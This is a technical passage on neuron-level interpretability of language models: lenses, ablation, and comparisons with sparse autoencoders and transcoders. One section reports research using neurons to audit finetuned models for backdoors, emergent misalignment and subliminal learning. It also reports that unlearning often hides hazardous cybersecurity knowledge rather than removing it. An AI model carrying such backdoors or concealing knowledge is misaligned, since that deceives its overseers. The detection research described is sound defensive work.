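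We can also measure how often a method fails on units that definitely have a good description. Atkinson and Feucht report such a test of SASC, which summarises the phrases that most activate a unit. Its developers built artificial units that responded to known concepts, such as sarcasm or mathematics. SASC found the right description for 88% of them, but for only about 67% when the developers added noise or restricted the texts. These figures may be too high, because the texts came from the same dataset as the concepts. If a method misses a third of the simple units in a test like this, its failures on real neurons are weak evidence that those neurons are complex.

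An ablation then shows whether the network depends on one neuron or on a group. If setting a single neuron to its average removes the network's ability to use Hebrew, that neuron is essential to the feature. If the ability disappears only when we ablate a group of neurons, the feature is probably distributed. The individual neurons may still be interpretable, though, because two neurons that both respond only to French could each compensate for the loss of the other. We need both the descriptions and the ablations to distinguish this redundancy from superposition.

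Even an accurate description of what activates a neuron can leave out what the neuron does. In Shone and Dunlap's two prompts, a Llama neuron promotes "John", but the automatic description of its activations doesn't mention that name.

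## Reading and testing what a neuron contributes

The texts that activate a neuron show when it fires, but not how it affects the model's output. To find that out, researchers can translate the neuron's output vector into tokens, push the model's activations along that vector, or switch the neuron off.

### From an output vector to a list of tokens

The simplest translation uses the model's own final matrix, W_U, which has one row u_t for each token t. The model multiplies this matrix by the final residual stream to score the possible next tokens, but we can also multiply it by a neuron's output vector w. If the neuron's activation is a and no later layer reacts to it, the neuron changes the score of token t by

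a (u_t · w) / s,

where s is the number by which the final normalisation divides the stream (with its learned scales folded into W_U). This number is the same for every token, so sorting the tokens by u_t · w shows which ones the neuron promotes most. Reversing w reverses the order, so the tokens at the bottom of the list are the ones the neuron promotes when its activation is negative.

The logit lens applies the same multiplication to the whole residual stream at an intermediate layer. Logits are the scores the model converts into probabilities. *The logit lens zoo* (mischief, 2026) describes many variants and loosely defines a lens as anything that turns a model's activations into something people can partly interpret.

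Direct projection uses no text, so a narrow dataset can't distort its results as it did the readings of BERT's coordinates. It works best for neurons in the last layer, such as the OLMo neuron that promotes or suppresses "again", because no later layer can alter what they add. A neuron in an earlier layer may affect the output mainly through later neurons that respond to it, and direct projection leaves out these indirect effects.

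### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, includes indirect effects, averaged over many contexts. It comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic.

Suppose we slightly change the residual stream h_ℓ after layer ℓ, at token position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is nearly proportional to the change, and a matrix called the Jacobian describes it. Each entry gives the sensitivity of one coordinate of the final stream to one coordinate of h_ℓ. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices:

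J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The average E covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The lens then turns a residual stream h into a probability for each token:

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and softmax converts scores into probabilities. To read a neuron in layer ℓ, we can put its output vector in place of h and rank the tokens by W_U J_ℓ w. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, the ranking is the same as for direct projection.

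For example, suppose a stream has one coordinate for "France" and one for "Paris", and each token's score is its coordinate. A neuron in a middle layer has the output vector (1, 0), so direct projection gives 1 for "France" and 0 for "Paris". A later neuron adds 2 units of "Paris" for every unit of "France", but only in questions about capitals, which make up a quarter of the prompts. The average sensitivity of "Paris" to "France" is then 0.5, so the J-lens gives 1 for "France" and 0.5 for "Paris". The J-lens includes the later neuron's effect, which direct projection misses, but it still ranks "France" first, even though in questions about capitals the middle-layer neuron adds 2 to the score for "Paris" and only 1 to the score for "France".

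Averaging over contexts is meant to separate an activation's general effect on a model's output from how the model uses it in one context. But opposite effects can cancel. If a neuron raises a token's score by 2 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 2 in the other half, its average effect is zero.

The J-lens has other limits. Its readouts are noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. Its standard form covers only single tokens, so "social security" has no entry. Most of the features a model represents lie outside what the paper calls the J-space, the set of activations that can be formed by combining a small number of J-lens vectors. Even a random vector has a highest-scoring token, so a token list is good evidence only if it is more coherent than the lists for random vectors.

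Anthropic reported an improved version, the J++ lens, in its *Circuits Updates* of October 2026. Some token positions contribute very noisy sensitivities, which corrupt the average. The J++ lens therefore groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster and learns how to weight them. In practice, this weighting mostly removes the clusters that give poor readouts. In Anthropic's tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens* offers ready-made J-lenses for 36 models, the largest being Llama 70B.

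### Pushing the model along one output vector

Researchers can use a token list to predict what a neuron's output vector will do, and can test the prediction by adding the vector to the stream by hand. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* reports this test for all 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B. The experimenters pushed the model along one output vector at a time, in both directions, and asked "Who are you?" In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model identified itself as someone or something other than an AI. For example, it said it was a smallpox virus when they pushed neuron 271 in layer 7 upwards.

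The added vector was at first 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer. The experimenters shortened it only if the reply was incoherent, and never to less than half the stream's typical length. A single neuron would rarely contribute this much, since the stream is the sum of everything the earlier layers have added. The experiment therefore shows what an output vector can make the model do, which may not be what the neuron ordinarily does.

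Under strong pushes, about a third of the replies changed when the experimenters changed only which prompts the computer processed together. Clear personas were more stable, with 536 of 580 reappearing in reruns.

### Switching a neuron off

Ablation tests whether a neuron matters under ordinary conditions. We run the model once as usual and once with the neuron's activation fixed at zero or at its average, then compare the outputs. Zero is simpler, but Arora and colleagues warn that it may produce activations unlike the model's normal ones. Suppose a neuron's activation is always between 3.9 and 4.1. The activation carries almost no information about the text, but later layers may depend on the constant amount it adds. Setting it to zero could change the output a lot and make the neuron look important, whereas setting it to its average would change almost nothing.

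An ablation that has no effect doesn't prove that the neuron is useless. Suppose the right answer to a question leads its only serious rival by 4 points because 20 neurons each add 0.2 to the lead. The table shows what happens as we ablate more of them.

| Neurons ablated | Lead of the right answer | Probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 98.2% |
| 1 | 3.8 | 97.8% |
| 10 | 2.0 | 88.1% |
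| 15 | 1.0 | 73.1% |
| 20 | 0.0 | 50.0% |

Ablating any one of the 20 neurons lowers the probability by only 0.4 percentage points. These drops add up to about 8 points, but ablating all 20 together lowers the probability by 48 points. If we tested the neurons one at a time and checked only whether the answer changed, we would conclude that none of them mattered.

A backup can hide a neuron's role even more completely. Suppose one neuron supplies the whole 4-point lead, and a neuron in a later layer supplies those 4 points only when the first neuron's contribution is missing. Ablating either neuron alone has no effect, but ablating both removes the lead. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons and therefore about 105 billion pairs, too many to test one by one. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found backups among the attention heads of GPT-2 small. When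 they disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output, other heads took over the copying.

One way to detect a backup is to ablate the first neuron while holding all later layers at their normal activations. This prevents the backup from compensating, so the lead drops by the full 4 points. A large effect when the later layers are held fixed, but none when they can change, suggests that something is compensating for the ablated neuron.

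The measured effect of ablating a neuron also depends on the text. Ablating a neuron that responds to Hebrew should change nothing on English text. Even on varied text, most neurons matter little at any given moment. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model, choosing them again for each forward pass, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

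Ablating a whole group of neurons solves some of these problems, but it also damages any other features those neurons help represent. In the two-neuron rotated code, for instance, ablating both neurons removes both French and Python. To show that a group represents one particular feature, a researcher therefore has to check that unrelated abilities survive.

### Does a neuron add one thing or several?

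Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic used these methods to re-examine the main objections to studying neurons. They considered what makes a neuron fire and also read its output vector with the J-lens. They then tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

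A network could easily have been built otherwise. Suppose the residual stream has separate, perpendicular directions for French and baseball. One way to write "French" into the stream is with a single neuron whose output vector is the French direction. Another is to use two neurons:

- neuron A adds 0.71 of French and 0.71 of baseball
- neuron B adds 0.71 of French and −0.71 of baseball.

If neurons A and B both have an activation of 1, the baseball parts cancel and the stream receives 1.41 of French. Reversing the sign of neuron B's activation writes baseball instead. Each neuron contributes both concepts whenever it fires, even though the layer adds only one to the stream. A lens would show words for both French and baseball at the top of neuron A's list. Shone and Dunlap's figure suggests that language models rarely write concepts this way.

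The result is consistent with the earlier finding that neurons fire on unrelated inputs. The Llama neuron from the first section, number 2760 in layer 28, promotes "John" in a prompt about a password cracker and in one about a Gospel. It does so at its negative pole, so "John" appears at the bottom of its output vector's token list instead of the top.

Whether this neuron is polysemantic depends on whether we compare what makes it fire or what it contributes. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* defines the term by what makes a neuron fire. By that definition the neuron is polysemantic, because password cracking and the New Testament are unrelated topics. But its contribution is the same in both prompts. Tigges and colleagues argue that responses that look unrelated may have something in common that becomes clear only when we understand the computation. Here, "John" is a likely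 next word in both prompts. That is a property of the text so far, and the model represents and uses it, so it counts as a feature in the broader sense, and the neuron has one feature as far as these two prompts go.

Every neuron has a fixed output vector, so each pole always adds the same thing, apart from its size. That alone can't make a pole monosemantic, or every pole would be monosemantic by definition. The vector must also stand for one concept rather than a mixture like neuron A's. The 1% figure is informative because it concerns this second requirement, which a pole can fail.

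The neuron's single meaning is also narrow. The neuron might be very useful for making the model output "John", but it can't be used to tell whether the model is processing text about password cracking, because it fires on the Gospel too.

The J-lens may also miss some mixtures because it can't show a second component that has no corresponding token, and most features lie outside the J-space. It is least reliable in the first third of the layers, and the 2023 probing study by Gurnee and colleagues found the strongest signs of superposition in the first quarter. The 1% figure is therefore better evidence about middle and late neurons that promote words than about early neurons that detect phrases.

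### The same vector in different layers

Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output vector keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Earlier studies had suggested that models represent the same concept differently from layer to layer. In that case, a vector that promotes "John" after layer 28 might have a completely different effect after layer 15, and researchers would need a separate dictionary for each layer.

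A concept's direction plausibly stays the same across layers, because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. A vector that one neuron adds stays there unless later layers cancel it. To change the concept's direction, a later layer would have to remove the old vector and add a new one.

This conclusion comes from using the J-lens, which is designed to correct for changes between layers. The conclusion is compatible with the need for that correction if the changes are small in most layers and large in some. The logit lens makes no such correction, and its readouts become uninterpretable mainly in earlier layers.

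A vector can have the same meaning in two layers but different effects. In the earlier example, a "France" vector promotes "Paris" only because a later neuron responds to it. If we moved the vector past that neuron, it would still represent France but would no longer promote "Paris". The finding does let researchers compare neurons in different layers directly. For example, they could take the output vector of a neuron that promotes "John" and search the other layers for vectors that point the same way.

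### Facts that many neurons recall together

Fact recall is one of the hardest behaviors to explain by studying individual neurons. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the neurons of Pythia 2.8B recall which sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup to a few early MLP layers but couldn't explain how the neurons in those layers perform it.

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models recall facts by adding up several independent contributions, each of which may be insufficient alone. For the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads promote things associated with the Colosseum, such as Rome and Italy, while others promote countries in general, such as France and Italy. If each group adds 2 points to everything it promotes, "Italy" gets 4 points while "Rome" and "France" get 2 each.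 Without the first group, "Italy" would only tie with "France".

Shone and Dunlap also found that recall is distributed. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, and Shone and Dunlap conclude that models recall facts through several interpretable paths. This fits the additive account well. A fact can depend on many neurons even if each makes a simple contribution, just as a feature can be distributed without any neuron being polysemantic.

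This result is harder to reconcile with the failure to explain the athlete neurons. The two studies may describe different stages of recall. The athlete study concentrated on early layers, where a model has to combine the parts of a name and look up stored facts about that person. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons contribute to the output, and the J-lens reads contributions best from the middle layers onwards. Recall could therefore begin with a lookup that is hard to interpret, before neurons with easily interpreted contributions take over.

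The finding also bears on the layer that Garcia and colleagues built to store facts without training. They treat an MLP as a Hebbian memory, in which each fact adds its answer to every neuron's output vector in proportion to how strongly the neuron responds to the fact's subject. With hundreds of facts, every output vector is a blend of hundreds of answers, and a lens would show unrelated words. If trained models stored facts this way, the neurons involved in a fact shouldn't generally represent related concepts. Shone and Dunlap's result is therefore evidence that training produces a more organised solution, at least for the neurons with noticeable effects. Many weak, disorganised contributions could still exist alongside them.

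"Related" is a loose standard. For a fact about Paris, neurons for France, capitals, Europe and rivers could all qualify. Interpreting the result therefore requires knowing how often neurons that are active in the same text, but not needed for the fact, also seem related to it.

Readable neurons only partly help with deleting a fact, because many neurons have to change and a neuron that represents France probably contributes to thousands of other facts. Garcia and colleagues report that their layer lets people edit facts without retraining, but the builder of that layer knows exactly how each fact entered the weights.

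### Neurons against trained tools

In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Researchers usually detect or steer a model's behaviour with tools that need training, such as sparse autoencoders, or labelled examples, such as probes, but a model's own neurons need neither. Shone and Dunlap used either an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude or a simple similarity search to choose neurons in open-weight models by their top-activating passages, automated descriptions and J-lens readouts.

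| Use | Compared with | Result for neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Keyword or similarity search | Generally better |
| Detecting harmful text | Classifiers trained on labelled examples | Usually worse |
| Steering behaviour | Trained steering methods | About as good |

This is roughly what we would expect if neurons' outputs are cleaner than their inputs. Steering depends only on a neuron's output vector, while a detector depends on what makes the neuron fire, which can be very mixed, as the "John" neuron shows. But the labelled examples may explain the classifiers' advantage equally well, since they are used to train a classifier directly to separate harmful text from harmless text.

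Using neurons also requires some preparation. Someone has to describe hundreds of thousands of them before an agent can search the descriptions, and the best automated descriptions come from models trained for that purpose. But this work is needed only once per model, whereas a classifier needs new labels for every new kind of harmful text.

Shone and Dunlap then used neurons to audit finetuned models, meaning models that have had further training for a particular purpose. They compared each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. For test cases they used models with known hidden problems of three kinds:

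- backdoors, in which a particular trigger sets off a behaviour that is otherwise absent
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly much more widely
- subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they seem to have nothing to do with it.

Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that search the weights for these behaviours. They report that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. A description of the original neuron would therefore still apply after finetuning, which would explain why the comparison works. The comparison might work less well if further training were extensive enough to give the neurons new functions.

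The last case study concerned unlearning, further training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models trained to forget the cybersecurity material in WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, a mechanism Shone and Dunlap compared to a backdoor. A low score on the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the facts are gone. Checking whether the neurons that supplied an answer still work can reveal knowledge that no longer appears in such a model's answers.

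## Neurons compared with learned feature dictionaries

Shone and Dunlap point out that few of today's interpretability tools use neurons. Many instead use the features of a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder, on the theory that a learned dictionary can undo superposition. But dictionaries have faults too, and until recently researchers seldom ran the same tests on both neurons and dictionaries.

### How a dictionary learns its features

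A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations x, such as the output of an MLP layer, and computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each entry of f is the strength of one dictionary feature. The feature's row of W_enc, called its encoder, determines when it is active. Its column of W_dec, called its decoder, is the vector it adds to the reconstruction x̂. In the simplest version, training minimises

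‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i,

with every decoder held at length 1. The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, so the network learns to describe each input with few features. A larger λ gives sparser but less accurate descriptions.

Instead of using a penalty, the TopK rule keeps the k strongest features for each token and sets the rest to zero. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) used k = 32 and a dictionary 64 times as wide as the residual stream. In a third version, JumpReLU, each feature has its own learned threshold and is set to zero below it.

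A transcoder has the same form but is trained to predict an MLP layer's output from the layer's input. The MLP layer already turns an input into a list of activations and adds up one vector per activation. If we keep only its strongest neurons and set the others to zero, it becomes a narrow transcoder that needs no additional training.

Both kinds of dictionary assume that each feature has a fixed direction, that features combine by addition, and that only a few are active at once. Under those assumptions, the sparsity penalty can recover distributed features. In the rotated code from the first section, French text gives activations of (0.71, 0.71). Describing these activations with neurons takes two active units with a total strength of 1.41, while a single dictionary feature along (0.71, 0.71) takes a strength of 1. Both descriptions are exact, but the second has the lower penalty.

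A dictionary for the superposed code can have three features for the two neurons, one each for French, Python and baseball. Each feature's encoder and decoder both equal the direction of its concept. The dictionary reconstructs each concept perfectly when that concept occurs alone, but when French and Python occur together, interference makes the reconstruction half as large as it should be.

### Four faults

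The most obvious fault of learned dictionaries is reconstruction error. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, found that an autoencoder captured 70% of the variance in the output of a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and another captured 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The dictionary misses anything the model does with the unexplained variance.

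A dictionary can also split one feature into several. For example, a wider dictionary may have separate features for French news and French recipes instead of one feature for French text. The extra detail can be useful, but splitting makes the number of dictionary features a poor estimate of how many features the model has.

Absorption is a more harmful kind of splitting, and the sparsity penalty encourages it. Suppose a model represents the word "short" by adding two perpendicular vectors of length 1, one for the word and one for "starts with S". A faithful dictionary needs two active features with a total strength of 2, while a dictionary with a single feature along their sum needs a strength of only 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature can then stay inactive on "short", and a researcher who relies on it will miss that word.

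The fourth fault is in how researchers judge dictionaries. Heap and colleagues trained autoencoders on Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A language model then described 100 features from each autoencoder and used the descriptions to judge which tokens activated each feature. In the larger models, features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones. Scores were near chance in a control where each token got a new random vector every time it appeared.

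A transformer with random weights hasn't learned anything, but it still gives different words different activations, so a dictionary can find features for particular words. Heap and colleagues allow that such a dictionary may accurately describe what little the random network does. They also found that features in deeper layers of trained models responded to a wider range of tokens, while features in random models stayed specific to one or a few tokens at every depth. The description scores did not reflect this difference, so a good score is weak evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned.

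### Neurons on the dictionaries' own benchmark

Ye and colleagues evaluated neurons on SAEBench, a set of tests designed for sparse autoencoders. The table gives the main results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. For "top 10 neurons", they kept only the ten largest activations at each token. The "random neurons" come from a layer with untrained weights.

| Test | SAE | Transcoder | All neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random neurons |
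|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.70 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 1.00 |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Automatic description | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Removing a spurious correlation | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |

Dictionaries did better than neurons in automatic description, but most of their advantage disappeared when Ye and colleagues kept only the ten largest neuron activations. The neurons were the same in both cases, so their weaker activations must have made them harder to describe. Results were similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where the autoencoder scored 0.817, all neurons scored 0.751 and the top ten scored 0.807.

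Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries have only a limited advantage. This conclusion is less secure because some of the tests depend little on training. Untrained neurons scored 0.679 for descriptions, only 0.031 below trained ones. Two methods can therefore get similar scores even if one is better at revealing what a model has learned.

The last test measures how well researchers can separate two correlated properties, such as gender and profession, by removing up to 20 units. In both models, the autoencoder scored more than four times as high as the neurons. This is the study's best evidence for dictionaries, although Ye and colleagues found these scores highly unstable. In Llama, random neurons scored slightly higher than trained ones, at 0.053 against 0.048.

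One of the researchers also rated 50 units of each kind from the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing where the unit came from. The rater could interpret 14 of the 50 neurons, 18 of 50 when only the top ten neuron activations per token were used, 15 of the autoencoder features and 27 of the transcoder features. Most of the transcoder's lead came from units that responded to surface patterns such as punctuation or a particular word. The counts of units that represented broader concepts were close, at 8, 9, 9 and 11 respectively. One rater and 50 units of each kind are too few to establish small differences, but the large gap that Bricken and colleagues found between features and neurons did not reappear.

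These tests probably underestimate neurons, because Ye and colleagues counted only positive activations as firing, which leaves out the negative poles of gated neurons.

The two methods can score similarly and still find different features. Ye and colleagues compared the transcoder's decoders with the neurons' output vectors and found that 66% of the transcoder's features had no neuron with a cosine similarity above 0.3. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Only 3.2% had a neuron with a similarity above 0.9. These figures miss features that copy a neuron's negative pole, because their decoders point in the opposite direction to the neuron's output vector. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had broken the neurons' mixed activity into simpler parts or learned features that the layer doesn't have.

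### Transcoder features that copy neurons

In October 2026, Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the encoder and decoder of each transcoder feature with both poles of each neuron. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder closely matches one of a neuron's effective encoders (w_up + w_gate or w_up − w_gate) and its decoder closely matches the same neuron's output vector, up to sign. Their usual threshold is a cosine similarity of 0.6 or 0.7.

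Such matches don't arise by chance, because the residual stream of Gemma 3 4B has 2,560 dimensions, and the best of 20,480 random directions would typically have a similarity of only about 0.08 to a given vector. In most of the transcoders, neuron features formed a distinct cluster, so their count doesn't depend much on the exact threshold.

They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. The table gives averages for the first and second halves of six of the models, at a threshold of 0.7.

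| Model | Share of dictionary, first half → second half | Share of active features, first half → second half |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (sparser version) | 2.6% → 7.2% | 22% → 53% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.9% → 17.7% | 22% → 55% |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 3.8% → 3.8% | 26% → 14% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 6.5% → 9.4% | 46% → 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.9% → 31.1% | 24% → 34% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8.4% → 7.2% | 10% → 25% |

Across all 13, neuron features made up 4% to 31% of the dictionary in the second half of the model and 14% to 59% of the active features. Their share of active features is mostly much larger because they fire, on average, more than ten times as often as other features. Their share of the dictionary also depends on its size. A layer has a fixed number of neurons to copy, so widening the dictionary mainly adds other kinds of features.

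In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features are almost absent from the earliest layers and account for more than half of the activity by the middle of the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest that early neurons may be more polysemantic and so less useful to copy, which would fit the signs of superposition that Gurnee and colleagues found in early layers. But for two of the 13 transcoders, neuron features had a higher share of activity in the first half of the model than in the second. Across all 13, their share in the first half ranged from 10% to 46%.

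Neuron features are usually more selective than the neurons they copy. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, they fired about a third as often as their neurons, even when only the 32 strongest neurons were counted as firing. So one thing a transcoder does is keep a neuron's direction and discard some of its activity, much as Ye and colleagues did by keeping only the top ten neurons.

### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

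Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested whether a model still works when a few neurons or transcoder features replace each full MLP layer. They measured reconstruction error by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect copy of the layer's output, and the effect on predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 if the next-token probabilities don't change.

Simply keeping the strongest neurons worked badly. In Gemma 3 4B, the FVU was above 1, which is worse than always guessing the average output. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear correction for each layer,

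ŷ = W y + b,

where y is the output of the remaining neurons. With this correction, the neurons gave a lower KL divergence than the transcoders, although their FVU was still substantially higher. The same pattern appeared in their other models.

FVU and KL divergence can disagree because later layers use some parts of a layer's output more than others. Suppose the output is (10, 1) and later layers use only the second number. A method that outputs (9, 0) has a squared error of only 2 but gets that number wrong, while one that outputs (0, 1) has a squared error of 100 and leaves the prediction unchanged. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that adding more terms to the correction lowered the FVU but not the KL divergence. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

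However, the comparison gives neurons an advantage. The correction's training objective included KL divergence, while transcoders ordinarily learn only to reconstruct the layer's output sparsely. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't describe giving the transcoders the same extra training, which might have let them match the neurons. The correction also changes each neuron's output vector from w to Ww. The result is good evidence that the strongest neurons carry most of the information the model needs, but weaker evidence that their original output vectors are enough.

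### Does the transcoder compute what the layer computes?

A transcoder can match an MLP layer's output without computing it from the same features. Suppose the layer detects French along one direction of the residual stream, while another direction, for accented letters, is nearly always active in French text. A transcoder that uses the accent direction instead will match the layer's output well on ordinary text. But if we push the stream slightly along the accent direction, the transcoder's output will change and the layer's will not.

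The Jacobian captures this difference because it describes how any small change to the input would affect the output. At each token, a transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, so Shabalin and Piotrowski could measure which features made it resemble the layer's Jacobian. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two Jacobians was about 0.3. It was also about 0.3 with neuron features alone, but about 0.05 with all the other features together.

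In late layers, the strongest neurons, without any correction, matched the layer's Jacobian at least as well as the full transcoder did. This is partly expected, because the neurons' Jacobian is part of the layer's. The contrast between the two kinds of transcoder feature is more informative, because both had to be learned. The test covers only small changes, though, so a feature that fails it could still describe the effect of a large change correctly.

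Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. If a feature describes something in the model, both runs should find it. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder both had a similarity above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

In the widest TopK dictionary, only 22,000 of about a million features were shared between the two runs. That is barely more than the layer's 20,480 poles, even though the dictionary is fifty times as large. About 91% of the neuron features had a match in the other run, compared with about 1% of the rest. Results were similar for autoencoders trained on the layer's output, where 83% of neuron features and 1.2% of other features had a match.

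By contrast, JumpReLU transcoders with a width of 262,000 had 67,000 shared features. At most 13,000 of these were neuron features, so at least 54,000 were repeatable without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski report this result without explaining it, but it conflicts with their broader claim that only neuron features correspond reliably to something in the layer. Many widely used transcoders, including the Gemma ones in the table, use JumpReLU.

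In the TopK transcoder, the starting weights also influenced neuron features less than other features. The encoders of neuron features ended up unrelated to their random starting directions, whereas those of other features kept a median similarity of 0.48 to theirs. In the JumpReLU transcoder, most active features of both kinds moved far from their starting directions. The instability therefore comes partly from one training method and is not a general property of features that differ from neurons.

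Finding the same features in two dictionaries isn't conclusive evidence either. Dictionaries trained on the same text could both learn certain word patterns because those patterns are common in the text, as the results from random transformers suggest.

### Where neurons do worse

Shabalin and Piotrowski tested clarity with a sorting task. They showed a language model ten passages that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then asked it which unit a new passage belonged to. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the passages were the ones that activated each unit most strongly, but noticeably worse when the passages came from the whole range of activations.

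The weaker activations of a neuron aren't necessarily random. When Shabalin and Piotrowski grouped the activations of 50 neurons according to which other neurons were active, a language model could tell the groups apart 93% of the time. When it saw only the top passages of the four other neurons closest to each group, instead of the neuron's own passages, it chose correctly 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. We would expect this if a neuron takes part in several distributed features and the other active neurons determine which one is present.

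One such case occurs in Gemma 3 4B when a prompt asks for a translation of the Russian word for "red". Three neurons in layer 22 were active. One responds to "red" but also to "transparent", another responds to colours in general, and the third responds to similar-sounding strings such as "red" and "ted". All three respond to "red", but none responds only to "red". One transcoder had features that did. The decoder of one of these features had a similarity of 0.85 to a weighted sum of four neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.73 for the best single neuron. The dictionary had combined several polysemantic neurons into a simpler unit.

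The difference was largest for two-word phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski chose 1,500 phrases, such as "public health", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best detected each one. They included passages with only one of the two words, so a unit that responded to just one word wouldn't count as detecting the phrase. They also checked whether the text that activated the unit most strongly contained the phrase.

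| Units | Top text contains the phrase |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder | 75.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.0% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder trained with nested dictionaries | 21.7% |
| Qwen 3 4B, ordinary TopK transcoder | 2.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.6% |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B, neurons in routed experts | 20.1% |

The neurons did carry information about the phrase, but it was distributed across them. In the first layer of Gemma 3 4B, the best single neuron separated a phrase from near misses with an average AUC of 0.891, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With eight neurons, the AUC was 0.991, almost equal to the transcoder's 0.996. No neuron responded more strongly to the phrase than to any other input.

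This also shows why ordinary probing can be misleading, since a neuron can help to classify a set of examples without representing the property in question. On 113 other classification tasks, single neurons matched or beat single dictionary features in every model that Shabalin and Piotrowski tried. In Gemma 3 4B, neurons did better on 70 tasks and the dictionary on 18. These results don't prove that neurons represent the concepts more cleanly.

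The 75.6% figure comes from one dictionary, and the two Qwen transcoders did far worse. The training method matters, so it is hard to say how well dictionaries in general find phrases.

The last row of the table suggests that the number of units matters too. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains many small MLPs, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. It has about 90,000 neurons in the routed experts of each layer, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. Counting both poles of each neuron gives about 180,000 units, which is fairly close to the 262,000 features in the Gemma 3 4B transcoder. A network with more neurons has room to dedicate some of them to phrases, and the larger model seems to do this to some extent. The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of width.

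### Human judgements of image models

Most of these tests use a language model as the judge. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024, revised March 2026) instead uses 16,835 responses from 481 people. The study covers two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16, so its results may not carry over to transformers trained on text.

In each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Chance accuracy was 50%. Colin and colleagues noticed that people could sometimes succeed just by spotting a difference in subject matter, such as monkeys in one group and none in the other, so in later experiments they matched the subject matter of the two groups as closely as they could.

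| Model | Dictionary | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, subjects not matched | 83.5% | 78.8% |
| ResNet50, subjects matched | 85.1% | 76.2% |
| VGG16, subjects matched | 81.5% | 77.1% |

People did better with dictionary units than with neurons in each comparison, and matching the subjects widened the gap in ResNet50. They also did better on dictionary units from deeper layers, while their performance on neurons had no significant relation with depth. The classifiers' decisions depended on the dictionary units at least as much as on the neurons, so the dictionary's advantage didn't come from patterns that were clear but unimportant.

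ResNet50 was significantly more interpretable than VGG16 when people judged dictionary units, but not when they judged neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 has more superposition, since its dictionary units were spread over more neurons.

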